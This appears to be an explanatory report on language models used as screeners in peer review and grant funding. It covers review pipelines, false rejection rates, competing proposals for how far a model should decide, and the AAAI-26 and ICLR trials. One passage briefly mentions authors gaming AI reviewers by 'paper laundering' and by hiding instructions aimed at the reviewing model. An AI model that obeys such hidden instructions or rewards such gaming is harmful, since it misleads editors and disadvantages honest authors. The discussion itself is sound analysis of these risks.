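# Language models as screeners of manuscripts, peer reviews and grant applications

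## How submissions are screened and where language models enter

Peer review is the assessment of research by people with expertise comparable to its authors'. Journals use it to choose what to publish, conferences to fill their programmes, and funders to decide which projects get money. In each case, somebody checks the submission before any expert reads it, and somebody turns the experts' opinions into a decision afterwards. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can now do part of the work at nearly every step. A model acts as a screener when its output affects whether a submission, a review or an application goes forward.

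### From arrival to decision

A journal manuscript arrives through an online submission system. Staff first run technical checks on whether the files and disclosures are complete, whether the text overlaps with published work, and whether the subject falls within the journal's scope. An editor then does triage, sorting submissions into those that go on to full review and those that stop. Rejection by an editor or organiser without full peer review is called a desk rejection. For the remaining submissions, the editor invites reviewers, waits for their reports and decides, often after asking for revisions.

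Models can take on some of the technical checks, and companies now sell them for triage too. Hum, a software firm, has built its manuscript analysis tool, Alchemist Review, into ScholarOne, a widely used submission system. The tool is meant to help editors reject unsuitable papers faster. Hum's co-founder Dustin Smith says that editors spend half an hour on papers they should have desk-rejected in sixty seconds, though this is a seller's estimate.

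In computer science, conferences often matter as much as journals. They work to a fixed calendar, with thousands of papers due on the same day. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence at AI conferences. Partly automated checks of format, length and anonymity come first, and a paper that fails them may not go on to review. The organisers then match each paper with three to five reviewers, using software, the reviewers' own bids, or both. Each reviewer writes a short report, usually with several scores. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior reviewer, often called an area chair, writes a metareview, which summarises the reviews and makes a recommendation. An area chair typically handles 10 to 20 papers. Two to four program chairs make the final decisions for the whole conference.

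Some conferences also reject papers partway through review. Under the rules for its 2027 meeting, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) gives every paper three reviewers and rejects papers with sufficiently negative reviews before their authors can reply.

Matching software is older than the current models. Reviewing has changed fastest, and organisers did not plan much of that change. A reviewer may submit an LLM-assisted review, for which a person remains responsible, or a fully generated one, which a model produced without a person's judgment. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, use detector labels that classify 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), or 21%, as fully generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the count is an estimate.

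Organisers also use models. In 2025, ICLR tried an agent that read reviews and suggested improvements to their reviewers; 27% of those who received its feedback changed their reviews, according to Baumann and colleagues. AAAI told its 2026 reviewers to expect an extra AI review in the first phase and an AI-generated summary of the discussion closer to the decision. Researchers are working on the remaining steps, and *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for drafting authors' replies and metareviews. It is hard to tell how much of this is in routine use because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, conferences rarely disclose such automation.

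A grant application goes through a similar process, except for the final decision. The funder's staff check that the applicant is eligible and that the project fits the call. Outside experts review the application, a panel compares it with the others, and the funder pays for the highest-ranked projects until the money runs out. UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public funder, handles 16,000 applications a year and took a median of 195 days to process those that researchers initiated themselves, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. It wants to at least halve its processing times by 2031, partly through automation. A model could check eligibility, find reviewers or summarise their reports. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises proposals by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon,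 two research-policy specialists at University College London. They suggest that AI could also shortlist applications, for instance by checking whether an applicant's record fits the claims in the application.

### Advising, scoring, ranking and stopping

A model's power over a submission depends on what happens to its output, not on the stage at which it works. A model advises when a person reads its comments and then decides for themselves. It scores when it supplies a number that counts towards the decision. It ranks when it orders submissions and that order determines which ones people look at. It stops a submission when its output ends the process without a person judging the work.

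A model might report that a study has no control group when the paper describes one in an appendix. If the model only advises, an area chair can check the appendix and ignore the comment. If it scores, it might give the paper a 4 where three human reviewers each gave a 6, which lowers the average from 6 to 5.5 without showing why. In a ranking, the paper may drop from 190th to 210th, and a panel with time for only the first 200 would not consider it. If the model can reject the paper outright, there will be no reviews, no author reply and no later reader who might find the appendix. The organisers will not learn of the error either, because their records will show a rejection and no other assessment to compare it with.

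The same output has more influence in the later roles because fewer people see the reasons behind it and fewer chances remain to correct it. Roles also differ in which errors matter. A model that scores every paper one point too high doesn't change their ranking, but if there is a fixed pass mark, it lets through papers that should have failed. Good results in one role are therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do in another.

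AAAI used AI only to advise in its 2026 pilot. The AI review carried no score, and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) leaves all decisions to humans. The line between advising and deciding is less clear when software flags papers for rejection. ICLR (2026), in its retrospective on that year's reviewing, describes a system that searched for each submission's references in bibliographic databases and on the web, to catch references that a language model had made up. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flags first and the program chairs checked them again by hand, so at least three people had looked at a flagged paper before any desk rejection, and authors could still appeal. Because people checked its flags, the software only advised. If the chairs had acted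 on the flags alone, the same code would have been deciding which papers to reject. The same happens when an overworked editor rejects every paper that a triage tool flags, even if the journal's policy says that humans make the decisions.

### The pressure of numbers

Editors and organisers are turning to models mainly because they have too much to read. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, up from about 15,000 the year before. It needed over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as in the previous year. The submission count includes abstracts that never became papers. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, by the program chairs (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026), puts the number of papers at nearly 26,000. Submissions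 to NeurIPS, another large AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that almost all reviewers of these papers are unpaid, and many are graduate students or postdocs.

Growth in journal submissions has recently picked up. ScholarOne received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than in 2024, and 33% more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, according to Hansen's *The Pressure Point* (2026), published by ScholarOne's owner, Silverchair. Reviewers have not kept up. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), which draws on Silverchair's data, says that invitations to review have more than doubled since 2018, while the share that reviewers accept has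 fallen from 43% to 22%. Editors are therefore probably sending about twice as many invitations to get about the same number of reviews.

As a result, editors now do more of the sorting themselves. Editors on ScholarOne desk-rejected 1.69 manuscripts for every one they accepted in 2022, and 2.49 in 2025. A guest author at the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) notes that desk rejections grew by 72% over those years while submission decisions grew by 43%, and treats desk rejections as a reasonable proxy for submission quality. Falling quality probably explains part of the increase. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that the management journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions after the release of ChatGPT than before, and attributed nearly all of the rise to AI-generated writing. They say that many of the rejections come at the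 deputy editor's first screen. But editors also desk-reject papers because nobody is free to review them. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that turned down a bioinformatics manuscript for that reason, without commenting on its quality. A rising desk rejection rate combines the two causes, so a screener trained or tuned to imitate past desk rejections would learn from both kinds.

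Grant applications have risen too, most of all in 2025. RoRI reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries grew by 17% from 2022 to 2024 and by 57% from 2022 to 2025. Growth in individual schemes ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Rees and Wilsdon suspect AI, though Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) quotes their caution that nobody can yet pinpoint how far it is responsible. The same article reports that only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, against 20% in 2018. This may matter more for screening, because a first sift now removes a much smaller share of applications and the panel has to choose among many more that all look good.

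### The false rejection rate

A screener that stops submissions saves work, but it will sometimes stop a good one. Among submissions that full review would have accepted, the false rejection rate is the share that the screener stopped.

The share of acceptable submissions that a screener rejects is easy to confuse with the share of its rejections that were wrong. Say a journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which full review would accept 100. The screener stops 400, including 10 of those 100.

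| | Full review would accept | Full review would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener stops | 10 | 390 | 400 |
| Screener passes on | 90 | 510 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 400 rejections, 10 (2.5%) are wrong, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that 97.5% of the screener's rejections are correct. But the screener has rejected 10 of the journal's 100 good papers, a false rejection rate of 10%.

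The share of rejections that are correct is high mostly because good papers are scarce. A screener that rejected 400 papers at random would on average stop 40 of the 100 good ones, and 90% of its rejections would still be correct. The figure becomes more misleading as the venue becomes more selective. If full review would accept only 50 of the 1,000 papers and the screener stopped 10 of those, 97.5% of its rejections would be correct, as before, but the journal would lose a fifth of what it wanted to publish. Whether losing 10% of the good papers is worthwhile depends on what the journal gets in return, which here is 400 fewer papers to send out for review. An editor can't judge that tradeoff without knowing the share of good papers lost, and can only estimate it by sending some of the stopped papers to full review anyway.

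### Human review as a yardstick

Different reviewers often reach different verdicts on the same paper, so "full review would accept" is closer to a probability than to the settled fact the table treats it as. In 2021 the NeurIPS program chairs chose 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compared the results for 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. They accepted 22.7% of papers on average, and random decisions at that rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Expert review therefore removed about a third of the disagreement expected from random decisions.

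One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected.

Many of these were close calls. The disagreement falls to 16.0% if papers that an area chair had marked as movable up or down count as agreements. In other cases, one committee found a faulty proof or a similar earlier paper that the other had missed. Some authors also put their effort into answering whichever committee liked the paper more, which may have skewed the comparison. Still, the numbers match those from the conference's first such trial, in 2014, which Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that growth had not made the process noisier, but the 2025 NeurIPS chairs, whose conference was more than twice the size of the 2021 one, think that scale does add noise.

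A false rejection rate of 10% can't be compared directly with the 50.6%, because the committees were picking roughly the top fifth of papers, while the screener has the much easier job of discarding the bottom 40% without losing any of the top tenth. The same experiment allows a fairer comparison. The two committees' final average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If scores follow a bell curve, a human committee that discarded its lowest-scoring 40% would lose roughly 6% of the papers that the other committee placed in its top tenth. This rough estimate suggests that the screener in the example does somewhat worse than people at the same task, and that people would also lose some of the top papers.

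An author rejected through bad luck can submit elsewhere and get new reviewers. The 2014 chairs found that more than a third of the papers they had rejected later appeared in other high-quality venues. But resubmitting helps much less if a model consistently misjudges a certain kind of paper, because the next journal may be using the same model.

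## Three views on how far a model should decide

Most people in this debate see faults in peer review as it stands, but they draw different conclusions from them. Some want to rebuild it around models, which they think now review better than people do. Others accept help from models but want a person to make every judgment and take responsibility for it. A third group would not let models write reviews until they pass demanding tests. These views overlap, and some proposals combine them.

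### Rebuilding review around models

The case for rebuilding rests on two premises, which King and Worthington (2026), both at Harvard, defend in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. The first is that human reviewers often disagree with one another, miss major errors, resist unorthodox findings and favour certain authors, topics and methods. The second is that models now write better reviews. Their evidence for this is an experiment in which blinded judges preferred a model's reviews to those of well-paid experts. If both premises hold, a journal that insists on human reviewers gives its authors slower and worse service.

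Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, has argued that the model should be compared with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. King and Worthington's experts worked under far better conditions. They were picked by specialists in the field and instructed to read the whole paper and help the author improve it. A model that outperforms them should outperform the usual reviewer by a wider margin, which gives the argument much of its force.

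*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) describes one of several policies that King and Worthington sketch for journals. The journal publishes an official review prompt. Authors run their paper through it, revise, and submit the final AI review with a letter explaining where they disagree. The editor compares these with a second AI review, made with a prompt that the journal keeps private, and still makes the decision, calling in human reviewers only for hard cases. Bloom tried something similar on a paper he had already sent to a leading journal. The AI review recommended rejection and called for two more studies, and he wished he had run it before submitting.

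The main reply is that reviews help authors improve a paper and help editors choose between papers, and the experiment covered only the first. The experts in the study had been told not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, and Turner notes that King and Worthington say their results do not address selection. They also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if whole fields switched to AI review. Their evidence is therefore a good reason to give authors a model to use before they submit, but a much weaker reason to make human reviewers the exception. An editor would also have to recognise the hard cases from two AI reviews, and a paper would look easy if both reviews missed the same flaw.

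### A model as first-line reviewer

Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, propose a more cautious redesign for academic journals in general. Like those who insist on human judgment, they leave every decision to people, and they do not claim that models review better than people. But they too want journals to reorganise their work around a model.

Their reason is congestion. In their model, a journal that can handle μ papers per period and receives λ takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) periods to reach a decision. If a journal can handle 100 papers a month, a rise in submissions from 90 to 95 doubles the average wait. Submissions to *Management Science*, which published the proposal, rose by 22% in 2025.

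Under the proposal, every new submission goes to an AI reviewer that the journal has set up to apply its own standards. It writes a structured critique of matters the journal trusts it to assess, such as clarity, missing information or methods. Authors can withdraw the paper or write a short response, but they can't revise the manuscript yet. Human reviewers then receive the paper, the critique and the response. The AI reviewer isn't allowed to recommend acceptance or rejection, and people judge novelty, contribution and impact.

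Bhargava and colleagues work out when this would make decisions more accurate. They treat a paper's quality as a single number that every reviewer estimates with some error. If reviewers give the AI review a weight w and their own reading a weight 1 − w, the variance of the error in their combined estimate is

w²A + (1 − w)²B

where A is the error variance of the AI review and B that of the reviewers' own readings, averaged together. Adding reviewers reduces B. It does nothing to A, because all the reviewers have read the same AI review and share its mistakes.

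In the paper's main example, three reviewers working without AI produce an error variance of 0.476. The journal then drops one reviewer, gives the time saved to the other two, and adds an AI review that is less reliable than any of the original three. If the reviewers give the AI review a weight of one fifth, the variance falls slightly, to 0.463, so even a mediocre AI reviewer can help.

However, with the other numbers in the example unchanged, the formula gives an improvement only if the weight is between about 15% and 31%. At 50%, the variance rises to 0.65, far worse than with three people working alone. The journal can't set this weight, because it depends on how much each reviewer defers to the critique. Dropping the third reviewer gives the journal one fewer reviewer to find, but it doesn't help accuracy. Keeping all three at their original hours and adding the AI review would reduce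 the variance to about 0.38.

The calculation also assumes that the AI reviewer's errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the human reviewers' errors. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out systematic errors. For example, if a model consistently underrated qualitative work, it would lower the rating of every qualitative paper, and adding human reviewers would not correct this as long as they all gave weight to the model's critique.

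Their best argument is based on the fact that many reviewers already use AI privately, whatever the rules. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used it while reviewing. If several reviewers of a paper consult similar models, their errors are already correlated, and the editor doesn't know it. A journal that supplies the AI review itself can withhold it from some reviewers at random and measure how much it sways the rest. Bhargava and colleagues call reviewers' private use "shadow AI" and admit that their system would reduce it but not end it.

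The plan's ban on recommendations is hard to reconcile with its suggestion that the AI review could also speed up desk rejections of clearly unsuitable papers. If editors acted on the critique alone, the model would in effect be making the decision.

### Keeping a person answerable

Those who insist on a human judge see choosing what to publish as different from finding faults. Turner is impressed by King and Worthington's results and would give models more of the work of improving papers. But he thinks an accountable person has to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal, which he calls "a judgment about what a field should read". In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist James Zou similarly says that models are good at spotting gaps and that people should make the judgment calls.

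Accountability here means having someone who can answer for a decision, not only a name on the letter. The Times Higher Education opinion piece *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* points out that authors can question and persuade human reviewers, and doubts that authors would put the same effort into persuading a bot. This argument would hold even if a model's verdicts matched those of the best editors, because a rejected author would still have nobody who could explain the verdict, reconsider it, or lose standing for a run of bad decisions. The sociologist Hendrik Erz has used models to check his own drafts for years and considers them excellent reviewers, yet in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (2026) he sides with those who think humans must continue to do peer review.

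Members of this camp disagree about how much help a person may accept. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that PREreview, a platform for reviews of preprints, expects every review to have a human author but wants a policy on declared AI use that is not punitive. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* is much stricter and forbids referees and editors to use AI in forming a report (BJPS, 2026). Its policy describes philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not merely at producing truths. On that description, a correct verdict from a model would still lack part of what philosophers want from a review. The editors call their stance precautionary because they think being too restrictive is less risky than being too permissive, and they expect to revise it.

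Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson, two public health researchers, would divide papers between AI and human reviewers. In Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), they suggest that AI review simpler studies, such as cross-sectional surveys and systematic reviews. These papers would appear in a companion journal or be labeled as AI-reviewed. Humans would review complex work, including experiments, qualitative research and meta-analyses. The AI would run on a closed system that does not keep manuscripts or train on them, and authors would have to consent. People would periodically review a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers, and the journal would use any discrepancies to recalibrate the system.

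Only the second tier keeps a person in charge, so the plan is a compromise with the case for rebuilding. Its strength is that it reserves scarce expertise for where the proposers think it matters most. Patterson accepts that the first tier would be second-class in some ways, and says this is partly intended, because universities could then reward demanding research over a high paper count. The sorting rule looks unreliable, because many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis and a badly designed survey can be as misleading as a badly designed experiment. The random checks would also need to include papers the AI rejected, since corrections after publication reveal only the bad papers that were accepted.

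Critics of this position say that the human may be the judge in name only. The Times Higher Education piece concedes that the line between assistance and authorship is thin. When an editor relies on a generated score, or a reviewer submits a model-drafted report with few changes, it's hard to say whose judgment the author received. Bhargava and colleagues add that a critique supplied by the journal carries the journal's authority, which can make reviewers uncomfortable about disagreeing with it.

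Advice from a model also changes what authors write. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) considers a tool that only tells human reviewers which checks a paper has passed, such as preregistration or tests of how much the results depend on the authors' choices. Even if humans made every decision, authors would learn to produce papers that pass, and might neglect theory and exploratory work that earn no credit.

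### Testing before deployment

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They class automated reviewing as a high-stakes use of AI that needs rigorous study before deployment, because acceptance at a leading conference can change a researcher's career. They set two conditions that any automated reviewer must meet.

The system must preserve the diversity of expert feedback, because a second review that repeats the first adds little. It must also resist gaming, so that authors can't easily raise their scores without improving the science. Baumann and colleagues are most concerned about what they call paper laundering, in which an author has a language model rewrite a paper to please an AI reviewer, with no new experiments and no human checking. No current conference rule forbids this, though many conferences forbid hidden instructions to the reviewer.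 Baumann and colleagues conclude from their own tests that current systems fail both conditions.

Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out because the reviewers have different backgrounds, whereas models trained on similar data tend to err together. This is their answer to the objection that human reviewers would fail too, since they are biased and inconsistent, and some have colluded to accept each other's papers. If three reviewers make independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a third of a single reviewer's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to two thirds, so the three are equivalent to one and a half independent reviewers. Gaming works similarly, since a rewrite that raises the score from a widely used model works wherever that model is used, while a trick that flatters one human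 reviewer may annoy the next.

This is a problem for King and Worthington's public prompt, because authors can run the official review as often as they like and launder their papers against it. The private second prompt would offer some protection, though perhaps not much if the same model runs both. Bhargava and colleagues lean against letting authors use the AI reviewer before submission, partly for this reason.

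The diversity condition is harder to defend than the one on gaming. King and Worthington count low agreement between reviewers as a fault of human review, while Baumann and colleagues count it as a strength. Both are partly right, because the value of disagreement depends on its source. A statistician and a biologist who find different problems in a paper tell the editor more than either could alone. The editor gains no such benefit when two statisticians disagree about whether a proof is valid, because one of them is wrong. A test of diversity needs to separate these cases, but low similarity between the texts of two reviews could come from either.

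Baumann and colleagues think passing both tests would still not be enough, because a research community would also have to settle who is accountable for mistakes and how much oversight it will give up for speed. In their view, the expectation that models will soon improve is no reason to deploy systems that fail today. They accept that models may suit tasks whose results people can verify quickly, such as finding made-up references. For anything that influences decisions, they want organisers to test the system by attacking it before use, keep false alarms low, and publish the prompts and model versions.

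Supporters of faster change reply that waiting also does harm. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026) warns that the gap between policy and practice will widen if publishers do not act. Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, shares the fear that AI will make science blander, but also finds it unacceptable that authors wait half a year for reports that their own AI could have written in seconds. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Bhargava and colleagues also want randomised trials, and Baumann and colleagues accept that these can take place at real conferences, citing ICLR's 2025 trial of its feedback agent as a good example. But they insist that such evaluation come before deployment.

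### Trust and the loss of skill

Some objections would remain even if a model passed every test of accuracy. Verma asks whose values a model applies. Developers tune models on human annotators' choices between answers. The results reflect the company's aims as well as the annotators' tastes. Qualities that make a pleasant assistant, such as tolerance of other people's views, may not make a good referee.

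Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, expects review by models to lower public trust unless scientific publishing changes fundamentally. His example is an anonymous audit of work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The auditor had two AI agents repeat the economists' analyses and a third check the results, then reported problems without sharing the data or code. Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job. Whether or not the criticisms were sound, readers had no named critic to question and no way to check the work. Journals could avoid this problem by publishing their AI reviews and having an editor answer for them.

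One worry is that people who stop writing reviews will get worse at judging research. "Writing is thinking," says the biologist Carl Bergstrom, quoted in Mind Matters (2025), which nevertheless questions how much original thought goes into peer review. Graduate students and other junior researchers would probably lose the most, because they do much of the reviewing and learn to read critically by doing it. If a model takes over the routine checks, they lose the easiest part to practise on. A loss of skill would also weaken the safeguard that most proposals depend on, since a person can only overrule a model if they can tell when it is wrong. Bhargava and colleagues concede that they do not know whether reviewers would grow lazy over the long term, and the experiments now available are too short to measure this.

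### Where the facts matter

If someone thinks authors are owed a human judge, no experiment showing that a machine is more accurate will change their mind. Most of the other disagreements depend on facts that researchers can investigate.

The case for rebuilding review depends on models picking the papers that experts would pick, as well as writing comments that experts admire. If models can only write such comments, the case supports using them as a tool for authors, not as screeners.

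A preference for model-like prose would do the most harm where a model scores or ranks papers. Authors could then have a model rewrite their papers and move ahead of people who write in their own way. The preference would matter less in a tool that only lists possible errors, although it might still affect the tone of the list.

Other biases, such as favoring famous authors or disfavoring certain subjects, would undermine the claim that models are fairer than people. They would also violate an assumption of Bhargava and colleagues' calculation, which is that a model's errors average out.

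Finally, nearly every proposal relies on people catching the model's errors, through random human checks, reviewers who do not see the AI report, or trials before launch. If these methods reliably detect failures, journals could give models more authority step by step and withdraw it when needed. Otherwise, a journal could reject good papers for years without finding out.

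## Systems in use at conferences, journals and publishers

In most of the systems that organisers and publishers have publicly described, people make the decisions. Nearly all the systems that comment on a paper's merit are still trials, and the tools in routine use mostly check for narrower problems, such as the same review submitted for two different papers. The clearest exception is IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, which says it uses a commercial tool to screen submissions for quality. AAAI's 2026 trial is by far the best documented.

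### How the AAAI-26 system worked

AAAI gave every main-track paper that reached full review one review generated entirely by a language model and clearly labelled as such. It appeared alongside at least two human reviews, contained no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. Biswas and colleagues built the system and describe what happened to each paper.

The software first set all images to the same resolution and converted the PDF into text with markup for equations and tables, which a model working from the PDF alone had misread in early tests. The model then received both the PDF and the text, with instructions on when to rely on each.

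OpenAI's GPT-5 then went through the paper in five stages, each building on the results of the earlier ones:

1. **Story:** what problem the paper addresses, what gap it claims to fill, and whether the evidence supports its main claim.
2. **Presentation:** whether a researcher could easily follow the text.
3. **Evaluations:** whether the comparisons, datasets and statistics support the results. The model could write and run code here.
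4. **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms and figures hold up, again with the option of running code.
5. **Significance:** how the paper compares with related published work, which the model looked for on the web.

The model combined its findings into a draft that listed strengths, weaknesses and references. It then checked the draft against the paper, noted unsupported claims, factual mistakes and unclear citations, and wrote a final version.

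The team checked the output at two points. It first ran 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the results before processing the rest. When all the reviews were finished, a second model searched them for offensive or biased remarks, missing sections, clues to the authors' identities and ethical concerns, and the team read every review it flagged. The team found several papers that broke the anonymity rules. The second model did not have access to the papers, so it could detect insults but not factual errors, such as a false statement about a proof. Any factual errors that survived the reviewing model's critique of its own draft would reach the authors and reviewers.

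The team did check citations separately. It found no invented works among the 1,356 citations in 100 reviews, and only one real paper credited to the wrong venue.

The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each, and OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost. A single prompt would have cost less, but it caught fewer of the errors that the team planted in published papers. The team has kept its exact prompts secret so that authors can't write papers to suit them, but this also prevents outsiders from rerunning the system.

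The AI review was only advice, but senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers to reject after the first phase. Authors could reply to the AI and human reviews only if their papers survived that phase. A human reviewer can drop an objection after reading the reply, but according to the AAAI FAQ, the AI review would not change and the human reviewers would take the authors' response into account.

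### What authors and reviewers made of it

AAAI asked authors and committee members how much they agreed with statements about individual human and AI reviews, on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews got higher ratings than human reviews on six of the nine criteria. The gap was widest for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), followed by raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54).

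Human reviews did better on the other three criteria. Respondents found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors (0.22) and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). A long review that raises many points will probably include more good ones and more bad ones, which may explain why the AI reviews were rated better at finding errors but worse at avoiding them.

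Answering was voluntary, and Biswas and colleagues warn that respondents may not be typical. Only 2,009 of the responses concerned AI reviews, fewer than one for every eleven reviews the system wrote. Committee members gave 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors gave 65% of those about human reviews. Authors have more reason to resent a human review, since it came with a score that could get their paper rejected, so some of the overall gap may reflect who answered. Within the two groups, authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

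Among people who rated an AI review, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Slightly more, 57.8%, recalled expecting them to be useful, so the trial does not seem to have persuaded many sceptics. But 55.6% said the review showed abilities beyond what they had expected from AI, and 61.5% thought such reviews would be useful in future.

Committee members saw the AI reviews more as different from human reviews than as better or worse. Of those who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

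Of the committee respondents, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. If that rate held across the conference, AI reviews would have changed at least one reader's view of more than 3,000 papers. The survey can't show whether those changes were for the better. Because every paper received an AI review, AAAI had no comparison group for estimating how many decisions would have been different without one.

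The survey also produced 320 usable written comments. The most common complaint was that the system judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other complaints were about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of particular fields. The complaint about novelty and significance is the most serious for screening, because selective venues choose papers largely on those grounds. The system's design may partly explain the problem. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, about ten months before reviewing began, and it was instructed to disregard preprints when looking for related work. In AI research, the newest competing work is often available only as a preprint.

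AAAI decided to continue the trial for its 2027 conference with a revised system that still gives no ratings. Under the new call for papers, assigned reviewers see the AI review only after they have submitted their own, so it can influence the discussion that follows but not their first scores.

Other conferences have run trials. UT Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a study of how useful and accurate AI-written reviews are at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave authors feedback from a Gemini-based assistant before they submitted their 2026 papers. The assistant helped authors fix problems early rather than screening their papers.

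### Models that check the reviews

A model can also work on reviews instead of papers. The best evidence comes from the feedback agent that ICLR tried in 2025, because the researchers chose at random which reviews would get feedback. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) divided the submissions into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of each paper's reviews were due to get feedback.

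The agent looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the paper and the review, without the scores, and drafted comments separately. Further calls to the same model merged the two lists, removed inaccurate or petty comments, and put the rest into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked feedback that only repeated the review or offered nothing constructive. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

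Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group, which received none. The difference is about 17 percentage points, so the commonly quoted figure of 27% overstates the effect of the feedback. This comparison excludes another 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but didn't get any, mostly because they were already well written. Even if none of those had been revised, the difference would still be 13 points, a large effect for an optional comment.

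The revised reviews were on average 80 words longer. Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. However, these 100 came from reviewers who had accepted most of the agent's suggestions, so the result doesn't represent the typical review.

The agent improved the wording of reviews more than their accuracy. It was supposed to point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage that showed the mistake, and it rarely did. Even when it did, the reviewer might ask for something else. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

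Feedback had little effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The change in average scores did not differ significantly between the two groups either. This may reassure organisers who want better reviews without letting a model influence the outcome, but there is also no sign that clearer reviews led the committee to choose different papers.

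Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, interviewed and surveyed reviewers who had used a tool that gave AI feedback on their reviews in a live review process. They found both benefits and tensions, and suggested designs meant to protect reviewers' expertise and responsibility.

To find poor reviews in 2026, ICLR ran two detectors of machine-written text on all of its more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had labelled as entirely generated. According to ICLR, the chairs were to treat this label as one sign of a poor review among others, much as they would treat unusual brevity.

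IOP Publishing's Duplicate Review Checker compares each review with earlier ones to catch reviewers who send the same text for several manuscripts and "review mills" that produce fake reviews, often to gain citations for paying customers. Holst (2026), in *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews*, reports that the tool has processed around half a million reviews dating back to 2020 and found nearly 2,500 in which more than 60% of the content closely matched other reviews. Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues, in *AI in Peer Review*, report that 89 of these were exact duplicates and more than 750 overlapped with another review by at least 80%.

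IOP routinely uses the checker on all of its own journals and some of its partners'. IOP describes it as a machine-learning tool, and nothing suggests that it uses a large language model. Its results are also much easier to verify than a judgment of quality, because the research integrity team can compare the two reports. If a report is a duplicate, IOP discards it and finds new reviewers.

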